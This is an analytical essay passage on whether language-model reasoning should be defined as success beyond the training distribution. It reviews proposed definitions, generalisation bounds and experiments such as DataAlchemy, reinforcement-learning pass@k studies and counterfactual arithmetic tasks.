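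- R1: it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent representation of the premises.
- R2: its probability of success remains high when the surface form of the problem is outside its training distribution. Bhatt adds that the training data must contain no isomorphic instance and no step-by-step demonstration.

Two problems are isomorphic if one turns into the other when somebody renames the parts, as when apples become pears.

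Taken literally, R1 is too strict for people. One of Bhatt's example tests rewrites the rules of a sudoku in first-order logic, a formal notation that many good sudoku players can't read. Their failure would show only that they don't know the notation. Bhatt concedes that testing every equivalent representation is an unsolved problem, but a tester can still check that a system's answers agree across a few representations it is known to handle, such as digits and number words.

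R2 is ambiguous because the "demonstrations" it rules out could be of a method or only of a particular problem. Schools teach long multiplication by demonstrating the method, so on the first reading no pupil's multiplication could meet the condition. On the second, solving almost any new multiplication problem would meet it. These readings correspond to very different senses of "beyond".

Bhatt also derives a requirement that accuracy should not collapse as a problem grows, for example when discs are added to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Meeting this requirement means producing longer solutions, which neither condition mentions. The definition also uses "if and only if", which would make the two conditions sufficient, but in the conclusion Bhatt calls them "necessary but not sufficient".

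### Complexity out-of-distribution

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on longer solutions alone. It equates reasoning ability with what it calls complexity out-of-distribution generalisation, which a model has if it maintains its performance on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example.

Their main illustration is Roman numerals. Most readers recognise I, V, X and even IV at a glance, but have to work out LXXXIX as 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 + (10 − 1) = 89. If a model is trained on short numerals and tested on long ones, the symbols and rules stay the same, but it needs more steps. They also contrast 3 × 4, which people know by heart, with 47 × 89, which they calculate.

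Samiei and colleagues distinguish this ability from two that researchers already test. Systematicity is success with new combinations of known parts, and productivity is success with longer sequences. A sequence can be long without being complex. The letter a repeated a thousand times leaves little to work out, while a three-line logic puzzle may take an hour to solve.

To make "complex" exact, they use a measure named after the same Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of an answer y given a question x is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y:

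$$K(y \mid x) = \min\{|q| : U(x, q) = y\}$$

Here U is a general-purpose computer, q is a program, and |q| is the program's length in bits. A test question is beyond the training data if its complexity exceeds the highest in the data:

$$K(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) > \max_{\text{train}} K(y_{\text{train}} \mid x_{\text{train}})$$

No algorithm can compute K in general, so Samiei and colleagues propose practical substitutes, chiefly the number of reasoning steps. They compare two problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In one, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and finding the total takes two operations. In the other, calculating Tina's pay for five ten-hour days with overtime takes eight.

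But a short program can run for many steps. A program for multiplying whole numbers takes only a few lines, whatever the size of the numbers. If c is the length of that program, then K(y | x) is at most c for every product, even though the number of single-digit multiplications rises from 4 for two-digit numbers to 400 for twenty-digit numbers. Once the training data includes one product whose complexity is close to c, the complexity of a longer multiplication can't be much higher. The same is true of Roman numerals, because one short program converts them all. So by the formula, the harder test questions that Samiei and colleagues give as examples may not be out-of-distribution.

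One of their main claims is that more training data cannot solve the problem, since one can always think of a test question more complex than any in the data. This is true if complexity is measured by the number of steps, but not if it is measured by program length and a single fixed program can do the task.

The step count fits the definition's purpose better, although it depends on the method. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 × 101, a single multiplication. The definition refers to the fewest steps necessary, so measuring a question's complexity requires knowing its shortest solution.

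### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

None of these definitions takes account of how much practice a system has had. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made that the centre of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task proves little, because a developer can obtain as much of it as they like by adding training data or building in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it started with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from these to the test. Without the weights and averages in his full formula, the score for a task behaves like

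$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Two students both get 90 per cent on an exam of unseen multiplications, one after practising on 20 worked examples and the other after practising on 20,000. They did equally well if judged by novelty alone, since neither had seen the exam questions. The first did much better by Chollet's measure, because the second was more likely to have practised on something close to each question.

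Chollet's approach also handles the pocket calculator well. Its engineers never entered the answer to 47 × 89, so the problem is in one sense new, but they did build in the rules of multiplication. Chollet therefore distinguished cases that are new to the system from cases that neither the system nor its developers had anticipated. He designed the ARC puzzles to test the second kind, using only elementary notions, such as objects and counting, that he expected every test-taker to have already.

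Chollet's measure requires an estimate of a system's priors and experience, which is hard to get for a person and impossible for a model whose developer doesn't disclose the training data. It also defines intelligence rather than reasoning. A theorem prover that derives results flawlessly but never improves would score zero, yet it would be odd to conclude that its proofs contain no reasoning.

### What Zhao and colleagues' bound can show

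If reasoning means success beyond the training distribution, it would help to know how far beyond a given test is. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure this by the total variation distance, which Højer also used, though he compared a model's next-token probabilities. For a training distribution P and a test distribution Q over questions and answers, it is

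$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of questions. The distance is 1 if no question can come from both. If half of an exam comes from the training distribution and the other half could never come from it, the distance is 1/2. The measure doesn't distinguish between directions of shift, so problems shorter than the training examples count as a shift just as longer ones do.

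Zhao and colleagues then give a theorem. Let the loss on each question lie between 0 and B. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, then B is 1 and the average loss is the error rate. For a model with average loss $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ on n training examples, at distance Δ from the test distribution, they claim that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected test loss satisfies

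$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

They present this as the theoretical foundation for their view that chain-of-thought reasoning works near the training data and breaks down away from it.

The theorem cannot show that anything breaks down, because it only puts an upper bound on the error. A system that has learned to multiply exactly makes no errors on any distribution of multiplication problems, so it satisfies the inequality however large the distribution shift Δ is. Zhao and colleagues correctly write in an appendix that a larger shift "loosens the bound", but a looser bound only allows for more errors and does not show that they will occur.

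The limit also becomes uninformative once Δ reaches 1/2, because 2BΔ then equals B, which the loss can never exceed anyway. On the exam that is half familiar and half new, a model that gets every familiar question right can't get more than 50 per cent of the exam wrong, but the theorem allows 100 per cent. The limit is this loose because the proof uses an inequality for quantities between −B and B. The loss lies between 0 and B, so BΔ is enough, which brings the limit down to the correct 50 per cent. Even this tighter limit is uninformative when Δ is 1, which means that the training distribution could not have produced any of the test questions, and those are the questions the definition is about.

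The last term has a different fault. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely the average of many independent draws is to be far from its expected value. This works for a model chosen before the examples were drawn. Here, the model was trained on those same examples, so a low loss on them may only mean that it has memorised them.

A lookup table makes a counterexample. Let the training distribution consist of random pairs of twenty-digit numbers with their products, and let the table store a million of them. The test questions come from the same distribution, so Δ is 0. The table makes no errors on what it has stored. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's limit on its test error is

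$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12 per cent. In fact the table fails on practically every new pair, since a fresh draw almost never matches a stored one. As stated, the theorem is false for models fitted to the sample.

Researchers can repair this limit by measuring the loss on fresh examples from the training distribution, or by allowing for every model that training might have selected. If there are M such models, log(1/δ) becomes log(M/δ). The smallest network that Zhao and colleagues trained has about 62,000 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, M is about $2^{1{,}984{,}000}$. With a million examples, the last term is then 0.83, so the repaired limit would allow an error rate of 83 per cent even with no shift. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) lists three subtler approaches,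 based on the capacity of the class of models, the information the model shares with its training sample, and how much the model changes when the sample does. All of them assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

In another theorem in their appendix, Zhao and colleagues state that the probability of success falls exponentially once a problem's novelty passes a threshold. They assume that every new symbol, operation or combination multiplies the probability of success by some factor below 1, so the exponential decline only restates the assumption. The assumption also excludes any system that has learned the general rule, since its factors would equal 1. The threshold works out to zero or less, so any novelty exceeds it. The claim that models fail beyond their training distribution therefore has to rest on experiments.

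### One computation with two training histories

Suppose a developer trains a model, then retrains it from scratch with one extra problem in the data, and the addition happens not to change the final parameters. Both versions solve that problem by the same computation, but under this definition only the first version's success counts as reasoning. It seems wrong for a difference in training that left no trace in the model to determine whether the model is reasoning now.

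*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen only three questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need several steps of work to solve a new question, while the second may solve the same question by something like muscle memory. The paper defines reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on intermediate results, so a model's training history isn't part of the definition. On this account, heavy exposure matters because it makes the search unnecessary. The paper separates reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces earlier text almost exactly, and from what it calls comprehension, which relies on learned associations that survive rewording.

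This suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that training history is evidence about the process. The teacher sets an unseen problem because a student who had only memorised the course would fail it, not because she thinks novelty turns the student's work into reasoning. If she could watch the working directly, the problem's novelty would matter much less. But a defender who gives this reply is no longer using "beyond the training distribution" as the definition of reasoning.

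Recall and reasoning also overlap more than the definition assumes. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memorisation as the foundation from which generalisation emerges, and notes that classical learning theory has long treated the two as opposites. In column addition, for example, the result in each column depends on two digits and whether there is a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Someone who has memorised those cases can add numbers of any length. Each step is recall, yet nearly every sum is new to them, and some are longer than any they have done before.

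Nadgir and colleagues prove something similar about learning from text. If the valid next tokens depend only on the last few tokens, every solution is a path through a network of short transitions. If there are |E| transitions, a random sample of at most |E|/ε complete solutions contains, on average, all the transitions needed for all but a fraction ε of the possible solutions. With 1,000 transitions, 20,000 sampled solutions are enough to cover 95 per cent, even if there are billions in total. In their experiments, small transformers trained on as little as one path in $10^{11}$ learned more than 95 per cent of the paths, by a measure based on the probability the models gave them. Models trained on short paths could also generate much longer ones.

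A solution can be far beyond the training data even when each of its steps is well within it. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and they place a model nearer the reasoning end when each step depends on little earlier text. Anyone who claims a model went beyond its data should say whether they mean whole problems, whole solutions or single steps.

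### Interpolation and extrapolation in high dimensions

Researchers often describe the contrast between recall and reasoning as one between interpolation and extrapolation. If the data cover temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, a prediction at 25 degrees is interpolation and a prediction at 60 is extrapolation. With several variables, a common rule is that a prediction is interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the data. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

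Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that under this rule interpolation practically never happens with data such as images. A rough calculation shows why. Take 1,000 random points whose coordinates are independent, and draw one more in the same way. The probability that its first coordinate lies between the smallest and largest already drawn is 999/1,001. To be inside the hull, the point has to pass this test on every coordinate. A colour image of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 coordinates. With only 5,000, the probability of passing is already no more than

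$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.00005$$

Text is a still more extreme case. A standard way to represent a token numerically is as a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. With this encoding, every text of a given length is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others. Any text that is not in the data word for word therefore counts as extrapolation, even if it differs by only a comma.

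The definition doesn't have to use the convex hull to decide what counts as "beyond" the training distribution. If it did, every model that answers a new question correctly would be reasoning. In the calculation above, the extra point fell outside the hull even though it came from the same distribution as the others, so a point outside the hull can still be entirely typical of the training data. The geometric result is a good answer to people who dismiss a model's successes as "mere interpolation" without saying in what space, but it doesn't affect definitions based on probability or solution length.

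### Reasoning on familiar ground

Most people would say that an accountant filling in her three-hundredth tax return of the year is reasoning, even if nothing in the return is new to her. She checks which rules apply and notices when two figures don't agree.

There is also evidence that people reason better about familiar subjects. Kargupta and colleagues describe the "content effect" that the psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated in 1968. In the abstract version of his task, people see cards with letters and numbers and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong, but they do much better when a task with the same logic is about a familiar social rule, such as who is old enough to drink beer. By Bhatt's R1, which requires success on every equivalent version, most people would not count as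 reasoning about this class of problems.

A defender can answer that the definition concerns an ability. On this view, the accountant reasons because she could handle a tax return unlike any she had seen, even if today's is familiar. That is fair, but it limits what a test can establish. A person who passes a test on unseen problems may still answer a familiar one from memory. Likewise, a model's success on new problems doesn't show that it worked out its answer to an old one.

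### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

The accountant example shows that reasoning does not have to go beyond the training distribution, and going beyond it is not sufficient for reasoning either. A straight line fitted to pairs of Celsius and Fahrenheit readings between 0 and 40 degrees Celsius will also give the right conversion at 1,000 degrees. This is extrapolation in the strictest sense, but it requires only a slope and an intercept, and hardly anyone would say that the line reasons.

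Success beyond the training distribution can be very strong evidence of reasoning, depending on what else could explain it. A random guess on a question with four answer options is right a quarter of the time. Neither guessing nor lookup can explain success at multiplying random twenty-digit numbers, but a fixed routine like a pocket calculator's can.

Failure is weaker evidence, particularly on longer problems. Suppose a system gets each single-digit multiplication right 99 per cent of the time, makes its errors at random, and never corrects them. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers requires 400 of these steps, and the probability of getting them all right is $0.99^{400}$, or about 1.8 per cent. The system's accuracy would fall sharply as the numbers got longer, even though it followed the right method throughout. Before concluding that a model has no general procedure, a tester has to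 rule out that it has one but applies it imperfectly.

The table applies the definitions to four cases: a lookup table of exam questions with worked answers, a calculator multiplying two freely chosen numbers, a student writing out proofs learned by heart, and a model that solves one problem combining familiar operations in a new way and writes out correct steps. Because a calculator has no training data, every multiplication counts as new to it, except on Chollet's measure, which accounts for what its engineers supplied.

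| What counts as reasoning | Lookup table | Pocket calculator | Student who memorised proofs | Model solving a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | Yes, if it stores the working | No | Yes | Yes |
| High score on a fixed test | Yes | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes, if the exam repeats the proofs | One problem is too few |
| Exact application of a named rule | Yes, for "return the stored reply" | Yes, for arithmetic | Yes for copying, no for logic | Unknown without examining the computation |
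| Search guided by intermediate results (Nwadike and colleagues) | No | No, if its routine is fixed | No | Only if earlier results guided later steps |
| Success on new instances or combinations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Success on longer solutions (Samiei and colleagues, by step count) | No | Yes, up to the size of its display | No | Only if it needed more steps than any training example |
| A conclusion new to everyone | No | Yes, trivially | No | Only if nobody had reached it |
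| Bhatt's two conditions | No | No, it accepts only digits | No | Only if it also solves equivalent versions |
| Chollet's measure (of intelligence) | No | No, it learns nothing | Very little | Depends on its priors and training |

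## Experiments on models whose training data is known

Researchers need to know what was in a model's training data to check whether the model has gone beyond its training distribution. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose this data, and searching trillions of tokens for close variants of a question is hard even for them. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, so that they can leave out a type of problem entirely and then test the models on it.

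### DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments that can show that models fail beyond their training data, which their theorem could not. Their artificial environment, DataAlchemy, contains only strings of two to six letters from the 26-letter alphabet and labels for operations on those strings. The main experiments use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end.

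Suppose the question is HUSP with the instruction F1 F2. F1 turns H into U, U into H, S into F and P into C, which gives UHFC. F2 then moves the U to the end, which gives HFCU. The model has to output the intermediate string UHFC, the label of the remaining operation, and the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested four conditions. An output counted as an exact match only if the steps and the answer were both right.

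| Condition | Example of training instructions | Test instruction | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New composition | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly out of distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Out of distribution | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The two zeros are less informative than they seem, because in those cases F2 never occurs in training and the model cannot learn what it does. A person who had only seen F1 would also fail. The result for new compositions is more informative, because the training data includes F2 in both positions, first in F2 F1 and second in F1 F2. Someone who had learned the two operations separately could easily apply F2 twice.

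In that condition, the written steps were right every time, but the answer was almost always wrong. This may be because F1 always followed an initial F2 in the training data, so a model could ignore the second label in those cases and still fit the data perfectly. Given HUSP and F2 F2, such a model would correctly output USPH, then apply F1 and answer HFCU instead of SPHU. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the models copy the closest procedure from training.

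The rare successes fit this explanation. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one can still get the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 with four letters, or about 0.006 per cent, which rounds to the reported 0.01. (An appendix gives the remainder as 0.1 per cent, but this count supports the smaller figure.)

Zhao and colleagues print one failure in full. They trained the model only on F1 F2, then gave it HUSP with F1 F1. It output UHFC, then the label F2, then HFCU. The correct answer is HUSP, because applying F1 twice restores the original string. The model applied F2 correctly to UHFC, so its only mistake was writing F2 where the question had F1.

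Zhao and colleagues found the opposite case, right answers with wrong steps, when they trained a model on F1 F2 and tested it on F2 F1. The model got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. Changing letters and moving them give the same result in either order, so the model could follow its familiar routine, from HUSP to UHFC to HFCU, and still reach the correct answer. The researchers call such outputs unfaithful. But faithfulness concerns whether the text reports what determined the answer, and the model may well have reached HFCU by the steps it wrote, even though those steps were for a different instruction.

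To remove this shortcut, they added F3, which reverses the string. The order now matters, since F2 then F3 turns HUSP into HPSU, while F3 then F2 turns it into SUHP. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every step and every answer wrong. When training included three of the four ordered pairs of F2 and F3, the models produced a fully correct output for the fourth in 7 or 9 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Some of this is luck again, because reversing and shifting have the same effect on one four-letter string in 26, or 3.8 per cent, but the rest may be a little real recombination.

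Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on every string of any other length, often cutting a five-letter string down to four. Models trained on text of varied lengths did better.

### Fifteen examples in 100,000

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on data that included some of the missing type. About 15 such examples in every 100,000 were enough for accuracy on the new instruction to rise quickly.

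They read this as evidence against reasoning. In their view, fine-tuning is a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution, and a developer would need another patch for every new kind of problem. The number of patches could become very large, since ten operations allow 100 possible two-step instructions but a million six-step ones.

The same result also supports a more favourable reading. The few examples cover only a tiny part of the possible strings, so the model can't have memorised the answers to the rest. It must have learned something general about the new instruction, and it probably did so quickly because it could already perform the operations and lacked only evidence that F2 can follow F2.

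Both readings fit the accuracy figures. One could separate them by fine-tuning a model on F2 F2 and testing it on a different untrained combination. The model would succeed if it had learned from the examples that operations combine freely, and fail if it had learned just one more routine.

### From toy strings to large models

DataAlchemy shows that a model can write perfect steps for every problem of a familiar kind without having a procedure that works on a simple rearrangement. Increasing the model's size from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters did not fix this.

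A model with richer training would not necessarily fail in the same way. DataAlchemy's models were trained on at most a few instructions, and treating the labels as separate would not have improved their predictions on that data. A commercial model is trained on millions of different tasks, and ignoring half of every instruction would make its predictions less accurate during training.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning them on DataAlchemy strings. On new compositions these models got 8.52 and 0.01 per cent right. After training on two-step instructions, they failed almost completely on one-step and three-step instructions. However, the fine-tuning used 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one narrow format. The results show that narrow training can produce narrow behaviour even in a large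 model, but they provide little evidence of what the models could do before fine-tuning.

### Longer problems and unfamiliar settings

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used more varied training and got a different result. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem begins as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and software then gives it a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Problems with more arithmetic operations are harder. The researchers counted an output as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

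In the depth test, pre-training, the first stage of training, included problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the resulting base model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. When Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model also improved on those with 15 to 20, which had not appeared at any stage of training. The model therefore succeeded beyond its training distribution, in the sense that it solved problems requiring longer solutions than any it was trained on.

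The gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the choice of problems. On problems in the original range, the model became more likely to succeed at the first attempt but solved no more of them in 128 attempts. Problems that are far too hard don't help much either, because the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. The largest gains, up to 42 per cent in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, came from training at what Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence".

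The breadth test examined whether the model could solve problems in a new setting. Pre-training covered one setting at every length up to 20 operations, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data or less, the model still failed on it afterwards. With 1 per cent, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. For the longer problems, its correct solutions also tended to have structures unlike those from the familiar setting, so it was not just reusing familiar solutions with different nouns.

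This 1 per cent can't be compared directly with DataAlchemy's 0.015 per cent, because Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning examples showed complete solutions to the new type of problem. In the breadth test, the model had to find the long solutions itself, with only a reward as feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better after mid-training, an extra stage in which the model learned to predict the text of worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same amount of computing, the combination did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5 per cent to first-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

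### Writing down the current state

How the training examples set out their steps also affects what a model can do. Nadgir and colleagues, who proved that a small sample of solutions can cover nearly all the steps in a much larger set, tested this with equations such as

$$-4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122$$

Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two kinds of solution. One kind gave the new equation after every operation (subtract 10 from both sides to get −4(2x + 13) = −132, divide by −4 to get 2x + 13 = 33, and so on to x = 10). The other kind listed only the operations. Models trained on the first kind got 97.3 per cent of test equations right, compared with 58.7 per cent for those trained on the second and 56.4 per cent for those trained to answer without any steps, so listing the operations alone hardly helped.

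When the current equation is written out, the next step depends only on the last line or two. The de Bruijn graph in Nadgir and colleagues' proof, a network of short transitions, describes text of this kind. Ordinary reasoning models seem to write text that is partly like this. Qwen3-14B kept 75 per cent of its usual accuracy on GSM8K when it could use only the question and the last 70 tokens it had written. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got no answers right.

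The evidence that models can go beyond their training data is more mixed. On equations, accuracy stayed mostly stable up to 12 operations, the longest in training, then fell markedly. On artificial graphs, a longer path counted as learned if the model gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. This is a much weaker standard than reliably solving a problem.

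Another experiment favours Zhao and colleagues. Nadgir and colleagues disguised the paths with a cipher that changed every few tokens but left the underlying structure the same. A model that discovered this structure would have needed no more examples than before. The models needed many more, roughly in proportion to the number of different transitions visible in the disguised text, so they had learned the visible patterns rather than the structure underneath.

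DataAlchemy's models wrote out the string after the first operation and still failed on F2 F2, so writing down the state is not enough by itself either.

### Composing known skills

DataAlchemy's models learned by predicting text. Models trained with reinforcement learning may be better at recombining what they have learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this, also using operations on strings. Their models first learned individual functions, such as f and g. After reinforcement learning on compositions, the models could work out compositions they had not seen, including some with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic functions. Training the models to predict the same data as text produced none of these effects.

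Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough for it to combine them. In the mathematics tests of *OMEGA* (2025), models often got more than 69 per cent right on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

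A model trained on some combinations of problems can often solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs examples of composition before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had already been trained on worked two-part problems, even though it had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Earlier training may explain the difference. If a model was trained on a lot of computer code, its training data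 included many functions inside other functions, even if it didn't include these particular ones.

Longer solutions can also differ in structure. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 18, one solution is (2 + 4) × (6 − 3), which splits the work into two equal parts. Another is 6 × (4 − (3 − 2)), where each operation is nested inside the one before. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements they had not seen. They mastered balanced arrangements first and remained weak on those nested to the right, like the second solution, so a single accuracy figure for "new compositions" would hide the difference between structures.

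### Does reinforcement learning add anything to the base model?

Even when a model solves more problems after reinforcement learning, it may only be producing more often what it could already produce. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

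$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B.

| Model | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 128, because it no longer solves B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128 than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In another run, average first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256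 fell. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models find correct solutions more efficiently but did not give them new kinds of reasoning.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems from GSM8K, and at least one of its derivations was correct for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

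Yue and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. For two AIME problems, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, and they infer that the base model was already likely to generate them. But perplexity is an average per token. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole solution is about 10^−97. The base model's own solutions are just as improbable individually. Low perplexity therefore shows that the two models produce similar text, but not how often the base model would solve the problem.

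In this dispute, "new" means new relative to the base model's output distribution rather than its training distribution. If a base model already solves problems unlike any in its training data, it reasons by the definition based on training data, but reinforcement learning would add nothing by Yue and colleagues' standard. Conversely, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested. Those solutions are new to the base model, but distillation makes them part of the training data.

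Zhang and colleagues offer a convincing reply to Yue and colleagues' broader conclusion. Pre-training data covers standard mathematics and programming problems well, so a base model can solve most of them given enough attempts, which leaves pass@k little room to rise. Their own model showed the same pattern on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on longer problems, where the base model nearly always failed.

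The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.5, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so 128 attempts would almost never be enough. If reinforcement learning raises the probability per step to 0.99, the model succeeds 82 per cent of the time. This is a new ability if we judge whole solutions, but if we judge single steps, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do.

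### Where the results agree

These experiments agree more than their titles suggest. No model succeeded on an operation or setting that was entirely absent from its training, which is unsurprising when the operation's name is arbitrary. Models did best when they already had the separate skills, had practised combining some of them, and were tested on problems only moderately longer than those they had practised on. For reinforcement learning, the model also had to succeed occasionally at the start, because otherwise there was nothing to reward.

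The failure in DataAlchemy's new-composition test is harder to explain, because the models knew both operations and had practised three of the four pairs. The most likely explanation is that three pairs are too few for a model to learn that any operation can follow any other, though the training method may also matter. Researchers could check this by giving DataAlchemy 20 operations, training models on 300 of the 400 possible pairs, and testing them on the rest. If the models still failed, Zhao and colleagues' case would be much stronger.

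## Testing the claim when the training data is undisclosed

Zhao and colleagues could be sure that F2 F2 was not in their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can be sure that a question is absent from the training data of those companies' models. Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledged in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that they had no information about the pretraining of the four closed models they tested. An outsider therefore can't show directly that a commercial model solved a problem outside its training distribution.

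The main worry is contamination, which means that the training data contains test problems or close variants of them. An outsider can sometimes prove contamination but can never rule it out. If a model completes a long test question word for word from its opening, it has almost certainly trained on that question, but a model that can't do this may still have trained on a translation or on the same problem with other numbers. New questions don't stay new for long, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

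Researchers therefore test the claim indirectly, using problems on which a model that reproduces memorized answers should perform differently from one that derives them, whatever the training data contained.

### Changing the rules

Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption in each. In arithmetic, they asked for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) works through one such sum. 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. The procedure is the same as in school, but recalling the familiar answer gives the wrong result.

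GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had these accuracies on two-digit sums when the prompt asked it to work step by step:

| Base | No worked examples | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

A model might fail because it hasn't processed the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given one in each base. GPT-4 got this right 90 per cent of the time in base 9. Its accuracy also fell on other altered tasks. When working out what a program does, its accuracy fell from 73.5 per cent in Python to 24.8 per cent in an invented language that is identical except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when the premises contradicted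 common sense.

These results refute the claim that GPT-4 applied one addition procedure equally well in any base. They don't show that it only recited, because a model that knew only base-10 sums could not get 88 per cent right in base 9 after 16 examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

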